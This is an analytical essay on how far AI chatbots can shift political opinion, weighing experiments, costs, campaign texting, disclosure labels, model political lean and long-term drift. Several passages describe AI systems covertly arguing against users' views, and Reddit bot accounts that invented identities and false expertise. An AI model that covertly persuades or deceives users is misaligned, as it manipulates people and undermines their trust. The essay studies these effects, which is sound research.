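Zaller also argued that the two chances tend to move in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they know enough to reject those that conflict with their views. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

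| Interest in politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Persuaded by a campaign | Persuaded in a paid survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | 4% | 40% |
| Medium | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |

If the three groups are the same size, the message persuades 23% of people in the survey and 7% in the campaign. Multiplying the survey result by the 50% average chance of receiving the message would predict 12% for the campaign. That is still too high, because the people who are easiest to persuade are also the hardest to reach. Real AI experiments show some sign of the same pattern, since Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics.

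### What it costs to persuade one person

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both steps together. Their two survey experiments measured acceptance. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of an advocate had about the same effect on opinions about immigration. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered in-state tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot persuaded almost exactly the same share of people. On the full five-answer scale, the advertisements did better by the equivalent of 1.5 points out of 100.

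The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents for running the model. A second set of advertisements offered $1 to anyone who took part, which lowered the cost to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, a conversation cost about $2.39.

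To estimate the cost of persuading one person, Chen and colleagues combined the cost of a conversation with its effect after five weeks, when support for in-state tuition was still about 5 percentage points higher. At that rate, winning one lasting supporter takes about 20 conversations. They compared the resulting cost with that of unskippable YouTube ads, which campaign practitioners put at about five cents per view.

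| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (people in a hundred) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The published version of the paper puts the range for AI at $48 to $75, as Simon reports.

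AI comes out cheaper because of the third column, where Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life but the chatbot would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked. With the median guess of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots. Even at 2%, it would cost $50, about as much as the cheapest chatbot.

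Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because field experiments find small effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. It may not be far off, since an earlier estimate for television was $200 per net vote. But a chatbot would probably also lose some of its effect outside the survey. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. Many of the Meta conversations were also very short. Only 73 of the 102 conversations with paid users had two or more messages from the user, while the median survey participant wrote four. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, each person persuaded would cost about $340 to $530.

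Chen, Kalla and Le later found that chatbots using newer models raised support for the same tuition policy 1.5 times as much as a short video did. An effect 1.5 times as large would lower the chatbot's cost to between $32 and $49. The advertisement would still be cheaper if it kept more than about 3% of its survey effect outside the survey, so how much the effect shrinks in real life matters much more than the quality of the model.

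Chen and colleagues call the result a cost per vote, although they measured opinions on a policy. Votes for a presidential candidate would cost more. The models in the 2024 American election experiment gained 1.4 to 2.1 stated votes per hundred people. At $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, each vote would cost roughly $110 to $260, even if the effect did not fade before election day.

Finding enough people is harder than paying for them. The survey platform Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. The Meta advertisements that offered payment reached 8,253 people, and fewer than 1% of them wrote two or more messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign that showed these advertisements to 130 million adults and got the same response would gain about 57,000 votes, or roughly one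 for every 2,300 people. This estimate may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in passing

People already talk to chatbots about other things, so a persuader might not need to invite them to discuss politics. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could make it argue for a policy during ordinary use. Kalla tested this with 3,160 people and a chatbot built for the experiment.

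In that eight-week trial, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy when the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A comparison group used only the unmodified chatbot. Kalla had registered the plan in advance.

The design separates whether people receive a message from how persuadable they are. In most comparisons between surveys and campaigns, the participants, topic and medium all differ. Here, people from the same pool used a chatbot for the same period, and the attitudes measured concerned the same kind of policy. The open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. This is close to the average effect in the British experiment with 19 models. The participants were therefore about as easy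 to persuade as people in other surveys, yet eight weeks of covert argument moved them by only 0.034 standard deviations.

The average could be this small for two reasons. The topic may have come up for only a few participants. If one in ten heard the chatbot's case, and it moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, the average across the group would be 0.034. Covert argument would then be almost as persuasive as an open conversation, and the average would be small because the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. Alternatively, the topic may have come up for everyone, in which case covert argument had little effect.

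Kalla's abstract does not report how often the topic came up, so it does not settle which explanation is right. The answer matters for predicting what a biased chatbot could do. If the problem was too few opportunities, a chatbot would be more effective on subjects that users often raise, or if it brought up the policy itself. More opportunities would help less if covert argument is weak.

A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a conversation meant to persuade. When someone asks for help with a household budget, a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can make perhaps one or two claims about economic policy, while the persuasive chatbots in the British debater experiments made about 37 per conversation. But users may be less inclined to argue when they don't realise the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

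The abstract also gives no margin of error for the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions might narrow it to about 0.05. With either margin, the covert effect could be zero. It could also be as high as 0.12 with the wider margin or 0.08 with the narrower one, which is at most a third of the effect of the open conversation.

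Timing could explain part of the gap. The abstract does not report when Kalla measured each group's attitudes. If the survey immediately followed the open conversation, that effect had no time to fade, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In earlier experiments, between 36% and 57% of the effect on policy opinions remained after about a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, 0.13 to 0.21 standard deviations would remain, still four to six times the covert effect.

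Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result supports this for a chatbot that does not raise its topic itself. It is also more informative about ordinary use than the cost estimates are, because Kalla measured opinions in the field instead of assuming how much of a survey effect would remain there. But the study covers one economic policy over eight weeks, and it does not show how much a slight bias would matter if millions of people used the same chatbot.

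### Texts and telephone calls in the 2026 campaign

Before the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns used language models to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only record what voters care about, while others also try to persuade them. Ace Parsi, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI," used such a chatbot in his campaign as a Democrat in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia.

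Parsi hoped the chatbots would help voters feel that the campaign was listening to them. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some companies that sell political texting expect the technology to transform campaigning, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool whether a person or a chatbot writes them.

The available response rates support the second view. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 1,700 of every 100,000 targeted voters would reply, and 170 to 340 would still be texting after an hour. The reply rate is close to the one Chen and colleagues got when they offered payment: 1.2% of people who saw the offer wrote at least one message to the chatbot.

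If everyone who replied moved as far as the Americans who talked to a model before the 2024 election, about two in a hundred would change their stated vote, and the campaign would gain 34 votes from 100,000 voters. On a ballot measure, where an AI conversation might move six people in a hundred, it would gain about 100. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that a brief exchange of texts works as well as a full conversation. But sending another text costs a campaign little, and 100 votes can occasionally decide a local race.

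A reply rate doesn't measure whether the texts persuaded anyone, because the voters who reply may be supporters who enjoy talking about the candidate or opponents who want to complain.

Phone calls might hold people's attention better than texts. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a team led by Ethan Busby had about 4,300 Americans talk by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views. Half discussed spending on national defence and half aid to the poor. Dolan (2026) describes the results, published in *PNAS*, in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. Whether the agent sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference to how much people changed their views. Opinions shifted more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

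Busby's team recruited these people through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can hold a persuasive conversation by phone, but it doesn't measure how many strangers would stay on the line.

American law also limits how many people such calls can reach. Since 2024 the Federal Communications Commission has required callers to get consent before using an AI voice to call a cellphone. According to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), the conservative group Club for Growth asked for a waiver in August 2026, and the commission had "zero plans" to act on the request.

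### Looking for persuasion in the midterm results

Simon and Tadepalli argue that the experiments make persuasion look easier than it is. Simon says that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their opinions very strongly and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Outside studies, campaigners have to deal with people who are trying to get rid of them.

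Tadepalli also argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

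This is weak evidence about language models, partly because the money bought AI-generated advertisements. Voters could not ask questions or get replies to their objections, and there is no reason to expect these advertisements to work much better than ordinary ones.

The election result does not show what these advertisements achieved either. Republicans held the presidency in 2026, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Campaigns may also spend more on advertising when they are at risk of losing. Heavy spending by the losing side could therefore have made no difference or prevented a worse defeat.

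Poll errors have the same problem. Suppose the polls would have underestimated Democrats by five points without any AI advertising, and the advertisements moved the margin one point towards the Republicans. The polling error would then have been four points, as it actually was. Polls can miss by that much because they reach the wrong mix of people or misjudge who will vote. They also include the effect of any advertisement voters saw before answering, so only persuasion after that would show up as an error.

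Even if the advertisements worked, their effect would have been hard to notice. At $200 per net vote, the earlier estimate for television, $187 million would have gained about 935,000 net votes. More than 100 million Americans have voted in each recent midterm, so the effect on the national vote would be less than 1%. That could decide a few close races, but nobody could distinguish it from a four-point polling error. But the midterm results are evidence against a much larger effect, such as AI advertising moving the national vote by ten points, because some other force would have had to cancel almost all of it.

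### Covert accounts

Foreign governments can use language models secretly, and Tadepalli treats their failures as further evidence. In the first of OpenAI's reports on covert operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Since these operations failed to reach people, they are weak evidence of how persuasive the posts would have been to readers. The reports also cover only the operations OpenAI detects, and an operation that attracts no real users may be easier to recognise than one that blends in.

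Researchers at the University of Zurich reached Reddit users with covert AI messages in an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly say if a reply makes them reconsider. Over four months, 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyzed them. The accounts inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. Some falsely claimed professional expertise or traumatic experiences. Moderators and users objected when they found out, after the experiment had ended.

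The experiment shows that AI accounts can join real discussions where nobody is paid to read their comments, but it is weak evidence of how much they can change political opinions. People who post on r/ChangeMyView are asking for counterarguments, so they are unusually likely to read a reply carefully and may be more willing than most to reconsider. The experiment also relied on public acknowledgements instead of measuring opinions before and after, and someone can acknowledge a good point without changing sides.

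The comparison between the AI accounts and human commenters is also hard to interpret because people choose which posts to answer, so the two may have replied to different kinds of users. The invented identities make it hard to separate the effect of the arguments' quality from the effect of lying about who was making them. The Zurich researchers described their results only in an extended abstract, which gives other researchers less to check than a full paper would.

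### Labels, warnings and declared intentions

Laws and company policies often require AI systems to identify themselves, but disclosure seems to do little to make people resist a political chatbot. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label attributed them to an AI or to a human expert, although most participants believed the labels.

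The same was true of conversations in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. Half of the chatbots introduced themselves as AI and half as human, and the estimated difference in their effects was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points out of 100. There was still no detectable difference after five weeks.

Some people may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. People in pilot studies had described AI as having a fixed position, which suggests they saw little point in trying to change it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people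 were more open to opposing views when they believed the message came from an AI.

The topic probably matters. Tomaino's participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, where they had no obvious reason to suspect a chatbot of misleading them. By contrast, Ballot and colleagues tested people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and found that a chatbot was more persuasive if participants thought it was human.

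Telling people about a chatbot's instructions or political bias reduces persuasion more clearly than telling them it is an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants a campaign chatbot's instructions, its effect fell by half. Warnings about political bias also reduced persuasion in an American experiment in which 2,144 people discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The strongest warning cut the effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%).

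Costello and colleagues, by contrast, appear to have found that announcing the AI would try to persuade participants made no detectable difference with conspiracy theories. Their best estimate is that the announcement weakened the effect by 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. That interval includes a loss of 5.5 points, which would halve the original effect of 10.9. Their statistical test favoured no difference over a difference by about 6.5 to 1, so a large reduction is unlikely but still possible. The two announcements also differed in content. Participants may object more to a political campaign trying to win them over than to an AI that openly disagrees with a conspiracy theory.

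General education about AI could protect people who never see a notice about a particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short general warning that participants read before a model tried to change their opinion. In one experiment, another group learned the specific motives of the model they were about to talk to. The conclusion in the paper's title, that the warning helps, is consistent with the results on political bias and declared intentions. However, the test favours the warning, because participants read it before every conversation, while a user at home may have read it weeks earlier.

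These experiments measure resistance only among people who talk to the model. Participants in the literacy experiments had to exchange at least three messages with it, even if the warning had made them want to leave. Outside a survey, a warning could also reduce the number of people who start a conversation. If it halved both the number of conversations and the effect of each one, the campaign would lose three-quarters of its influence.

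Using AI at all may also hurt a campaign. Most persuasion experiments don't measure whether people find AI outreach acceptable. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied this in the United States and Britain in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, and distinguish a penalty for trying to persuade voters from a penalty for using AI to contact them. A candidate who texts 100,000 people to win over a few dozen therefore also has to consider what the 98,300 who never reply think of the text.

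## From individual effects to a shift in a whole population

Some researchers argue that AI could change what whole populations want, even if no single campaign wins many votes with it. In a broad version of this argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) claims that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people. As AI takes over more of the work, people could lose influence over all three without any AI system seizing power.

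Persuasion matters mainly to their argument about culture. Until recently, ideas could spread only if people copied them. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm a successful idea could do. Now that AI can also write, select and pass on ideas, an idea might spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. AI could also generate new ideas faster than people learn to recognise the harmful ones. In the most extreme version, AI systems manipulate people so reliably that human judgment has little influence.

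Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The persona spread among models, but there is no sign that it changed what people wanted.

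They do not estimate how far opinions would move. Persuasion experiments can test one step of their argument, that people change their views when AI talks to them, but not the other steps, such as AI producing most entertainment or governments depending less on taxes from citizens' work. Tadepalli similarly limits his own case against AI persuasion, which doesn't cover an AI that controls what a platform recommends. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

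### A swing in one election and a drift over years

AI could shift a population's opinions briefly before an election or gradually over many years. A brief swing matters if it lasts until people vote. In 2020 the presidential margins in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin were all below one percentage point, so a one-point swing in the last week could have changed the result in each state, even if it had faded within weeks of the election.

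Public opinion can drift too slowly to notice in any one election. If support for a policy rises by half a percentage point a year, it goes from 50% to 60% in twenty years. The drift continues only if people keep most of each small change in opinion or keep hearing the same message.

A drift is also harder to measure than a swing. Researchers can measure a swing by withholding a campaign's messages from a randomly chosen control group of voters. Over twenty years, however, the control group would hear the same ideas from friends, politicians and newspapers, so comparing the groups would miss part of the effect. Opinion polls would show the whole change, but researchers couldn't tell from them what caused it.

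### The chain with numbers

The shift in a whole population is the product of reach, uptake, immediate effect, retention and the share of the effect that is not cancelled. The two examples below illustrate this calculation and are not forecasts. In the first, a campaign texts every voter in a state, and in the second, a company slants a popular assistant towards one side of a policy debate.

| | Text campaign | Slanted assistant |
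|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% of voters | 50% of adults |
| Uptake | 1.7% reply | already counted in the effect |
| Immediate effect | 12.9 points on a 0–100 scale | 1 person in a hundred |
| Share not cancelled | all of it | all of it |
| Shift in the population | 0.2 points | 0.5 people in a hundred |
| Shift after ten months | 0.03 points | depends on continued use |

The estimate for the text campaign combines the reply rate that Tadepalli cites with the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in paid conversations. It is probably too high, because few people who reply to a text will read arguments for 14 minutes. It is also much more sensitive to the reply rate than to the quality of the model. The most persuasive conversations in the British experiments were 69% more effective than average, which would raise the shift from 0.2 points to just under 0.4, while replies from 17% of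 voters would raise it to 2.2. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, across digital content, a message's reach varies far more than its persuasiveness.

The estimate of how many people the slanted assistant reaches comes from Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The estimate of its effect comes from Kalla's eight-week experiment, which averaged over everyone who had the stealth chatbot. That average already includes people for whom the policy never came up, so multiplying it by the share of users who discuss politics would adjust for them twice.

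The estimate of half a person in a hundred depends on the assistant pushing every user the same way. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each participant already held. If a company released that chatbot in an evenly divided country, it would move both sides towards the middle and leave the average unchanged. A company promoting one policy would also reach people who already favoured it, and they have less room to move. If half of users were opponents and only they moved, the shift would be a quarter of a person in a hundred.

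### Adding up small effects

People may use an assistant for years, so the effect of each eight-week period could add to what remains of earlier ones. Suppose each period adds an effect *d*, and a share *r* of the existing total survives to the next period. After *n* periods, the total is

d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If *r* is below 1, the term rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d/(1 − r). The table uses Kalla's estimate of 0.034 standard deviations for *d*.

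| Share surviving each eight weeks | Total after 48 weeks (SD) | Total after ten years (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 1 (no fading) | 0.20 | 2.2 |

On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, the ten-year totals are about 1.4, 4 and 55 points. Small effects would grow into a transformation only if they did not fade at all. With any steady fading, the shift levels off because the total eventually loses as much in each period as new arguments add.

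Real effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. On the curve that matched the earlier follow-ups, the effect fell to 44% of its original size, then halved every six months. If each eight-week effect faded this way, the total would approach about 0.10 standard deviations, or 2.4 points. If half of all adults used the assistant, the population average would move by 1.2 points.

The starting figure is uncertain too. The effect of Kalla's stealth chatbot could be zero, or as high as 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations. At the high end, the same fading curve would give a total of 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations among users, or about 6 to 9 points. The eight-week result makes a large drift less likely but does not rule out a substantial one.

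Nobody has tested whether such effects accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. A second month of the same arguments might add little, since the most persuadable users would already have changed their views. But the effects might also grow if users came to trust an assistant that is useful for other things, or started reading different news after their views changed.

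Another model of accumulation treats an opinion as the average of everything a person has heard. Suppose a fifth of what someone hears about the road charge comes from an assistant whose arguments average 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rest averages 50. After enough years, the person's opinion settles at 52. No effect fades in this model, but the drift is still limited by how far the assistant leans and how much of the person's information it supplies. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce or filter most of what people read and watch. In that case, much of the other four-fifths might lean the same way, and opinion could settle close to 60.

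### What rivals can cancel

If two rival campaigns text the same voters with equally good models, their gains of 0.2 points cancel out. If one side uses AI and the other uses professional canvassers, who were about half as persuasive in typed conversations, roughly half of the AI side's gain remains. Cheap access to AI makes cancellation more likely because a poorly funded campaign can afford a model as good as its rival's.

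Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could still tilt such a contest by choosing which positions their models argue for. Models can also be biased towards one side without any such choice, which may be why the models in Chen, Kalla and Le's second experiment were more persuasive when they argued for liberal policies.

Rival campaigns would not cancel a political lean that popular assistants share unless somebody noticed it and argued against it, or offered an assistant that leans the other way. *Large Means Left* (2025), which compared models' answers with German parties' positions, found that models lean left and that larger models lean further. A model's country of origin made no significant difference, so switching from an American to a Chinese model would not necessarily avoid the lean. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) also describes most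 larger models as leaning slightly left on average.

However, a model's average lean may not push users the same way on every issue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can be liberal overall but conservative on a particular topic. It also found that people who used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 received substantially more neutral answers than they would have from five other models.

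The political bias of the answers also depends on the user's political identity. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports this effect across 7,500 conversations with assistants from six companies. The scripted users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed in small talk before asking about subjects such as abortion and Catalan independence.

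*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) found a similar pattern in real accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two other models rated each answer's slant without being told which setting had produced it. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The results are preliminary and measure the slant of the answers, not a change in anyone's opinion.

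If the two parties have similar numbers of users, these personal slants cancel in the national average but may push the parties further apart. Answers to both parties can also lean the same way. If answers leaned left by half a point on the judges' scale from −3 to +3, and memory shifted them a tenth of a point toward each user's party, Republicans and Democrats would both get left-leaning answers, with the Democrats' leaning slightly more.

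Such slants usually show up in what an answer emphasises. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots have recommended candidates to voters, but the audit found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A subtle slant probably persuades less than an open argument, but users are less likely to notice it and argue back.

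### Models that lean without instructions to persuade

A shared lean matters only if it changes users' opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 616 British participants. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model either had no assigned position or had to maintain one side, and it was not instructed to persuade in either case. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. The effects below are converted from an 11-point scale to a 0 to 100 scale.

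| Model's position | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| None assigned | 3.7 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 9.6 points towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 3.8 points towards "too far" |

The model still moved opinion when it had no position to defend, by more than a third as much as when it defended the feminist side (interval about 1 to 6 points). Flattery doesn't seem to explain this shift. The model flattered or avoided challenging nearly all participants, but those participants did not change their opinions more than the rest.

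GPT-4o also argued the two sides differently. When it defended the feminist side, it engaged with the reasons given by 83% of the participants who disagreed. When it defended the other side, it did so for only 24%, and it more often hedged or changed the subject. Its training may have made it better at arguing the feminist side, but there may also be fewer strong arguments for the other side. Participants may also have felt that the feminist answer was more acceptable to give. A study of one topic can't distinguish between these explanations.

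In Potter, Lai and colleagues' *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with models that had no instructions to favour either. Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to about two people in a hundred switching sides. This is the change from before the conversation to after it, not a difference from a control group.

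In the same experiment, 58 of the 312 Trump supporters moved towards Biden, and the average leaning towards Trump among those 58 fell from 84.4% to 68.0%. Selecting only the people who moved in one direction will always produce a large average movement. Averaged over all 312, the fall is about 3 points, and the net change was smaller still because some of the others became more supportive of Trump.

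*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) compared deliberately slanted models with a neutral one. Democrats who talked to a liberal model became less supportive of conservative positions, and those who talked to a conservative model became more supportive. The estimated effects were similar in size (regression coefficients of −0.85 and 0.98), each with a margin of error of about 0.7. The conservative model had no significant effect on Republicans, possibly because they already supported those positions strongly. The neutral model unexpectedly moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on liberal topics.

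These effects are large enough to matter if they recur in ordinary use, but the researchers chose the topics and measured opinions immediately afterwards. The experiments did not test what would happen if people used slanted models for years, a question that Katharina Reinecke, a senior author of the study of those models, raises in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. The nearest evidence is Kalla's eight-week trial, where deliberate argument whenever the topic came up had a much smaller effect than most of these single conversations. A ten-minute discussion of feminism therefore probably has a larger effect than a model's slight lean has on someone who mostly asks for recipes and computer code.

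AI can also influence people while it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. People given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people without an assistant. Their opinions in a later survey also moved the same way, though by less. Frantzi and colleagues cite later work in which biased assistants changed attitudes without users noticing.

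Writing assistants could affect a population in a way other chatbots do not, because other people read what the user writes. If an assistant makes a writer twice as likely to argue for one side, readers see more arguments for that side even if they never use AI. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' account of AI shaping culture by guiding what people create. But Jakesch and colleagues assigned the topic, used a strongly slanted assistant, and did not measure any effect on readers.

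### Fox News as a precedent

Partisan television is the closest precedent for years of one-sided exposure. Conservatives choose to watch Fox News, so researchers can't measure its effect just by comparing its viewers with everyone else. They have instead looked for reasons people watch that have little to do with politics.

In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared how the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News. The channel launched in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. By 2000, about a fifth of the more than 9,000 towns in the data could receive it. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in the others, after adjusting for differences in population and cable systems. The comparison is valid if the two groups of towns would have changed alike without Fox News.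 One reason to think so is that the towns that got the channel had not been moving towards Republicans faster before it arrived.

Only about a third of households could receive the channel, so the effect across the whole country was roughly 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how much someone has to watch to count as a viewer.

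Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affects voting. People tend to watch a channel more when it has a low number, and the number Fox News received in each area was unrelated to local characteristics that predict voting. Where its number led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week on average, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher.

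They then built a model in which people choose what to watch and what they watch gradually changes their views. In this model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew as the channel gained viewers and, by their measure, became more conservative. These larger figures are less certain than the 0.3-point estimate because they depend on assumptions about how people choose channels and how their views develop. Removing a channel is also a much bigger change than moving it down the list.

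Even the small estimates matter for AI because they concern actual votes for president, which are the hardest thing for campaigns to change. If the model is roughly right, a one-sided source can change several votes in a hundred within about a decade, even with rival channels on the air. The minimal effects of campaigns therefore don't set an upper limit on the effect of years of exposure.

Suppose 13% of adults spent 20 minutes a week hearing a chatbot's political arguments. That averages 2.6 minutes a week across all adults, about the same as the extra viewing in Martin and Yurukoglu's comparison. If a minute of chatbot use had the same effect as a minute of Fox News, the vote would shift by about 0.3 points. Today's assistants are far less openly partisan than Fox News, which suggests a smaller effect. But a chatbot, unlike television, can answer a user's objections, which might make the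 effect larger.

Stopping the exposure may reverse the effect. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers' beliefs and some of their attitudes changed, but the changes mostly faded once most of them went back to their old viewing habits. This fits the accumulation formula, in which a drift lasts only as long as the exposure continues.

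The effects may last longer when exposure continues for decades. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites Foos and Bischof's study of the Merseyside boycott of *The Sun*, a Eurosceptic tabloid. People stopped reading the paper because of its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster, not its views on Europe. Attitudes to the European Union became more favourable in Merseyside than in comparable areas, especially among people who grew up during the boycott. A source may have its largest effect on people who have not yet formed an opinion.

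### Whether a large drift is plausible

One reason to expect a large drift in opinion is that an assistant could expose people to one side far more than a campaign does. Most of the field experiments behind the minimal-effects baseline tested one visit, call or letter during an election in which voters heard from both sides. People could consult an assistant every day for years, so canvassing's failure to persuade voters is weak evidence that an assistant would fail too.

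This is true of most of the field experiments. There are partial exceptions, such as the experiment in which a campaign showed voters an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, but that experiment measured turnout, not candidate choice. The Fox News studies also support the claim that longer exposure can have larger effects.

It is less clear that exposure to AI will be one-sided. Assistants adapt their answers to users, and people still hear from politicians, journalists and friends. An obvious lean would also provoke resistance. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) experiment, warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut persuasion by 28%, and the transcripts show that warned participants pushed back more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warnings given just before the conversation cut the effect by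 about 46% on average. Politicians who regularly accuse a chatbot of bias might have a similar effect.

Sceptics such as Simon argue that attention is scarce and that people already have settled views. Kalla's experiment also supports the sceptics, since even eight weeks of covert argument had little effect.

Campaigns that send unwanted texts struggle to get people's attention, but assistants have much less trouble because users start the conversation. Luettgau and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), found that up to 13% of eligible British voters had used conversational AI for political information in the week before the 2024 election. In the United States, 13% of adults said in early 2026 that they get news from chatbots, according to Pew figures reproduced by the Social Science Research Council. Estimates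 of how many use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Most adults therefore still get little political information from chatbots, but the share who rely on them for it could grow.

American voters hardly move between presidential candidates, partly because their views are already settled. Few people have a settled view on a new policy or an obscure ballot measure, and young people have had less time to form settled views. A drift in opinion might therefore appear first as a gap between generations, or as a change on issues that the parties have not yet taken up.

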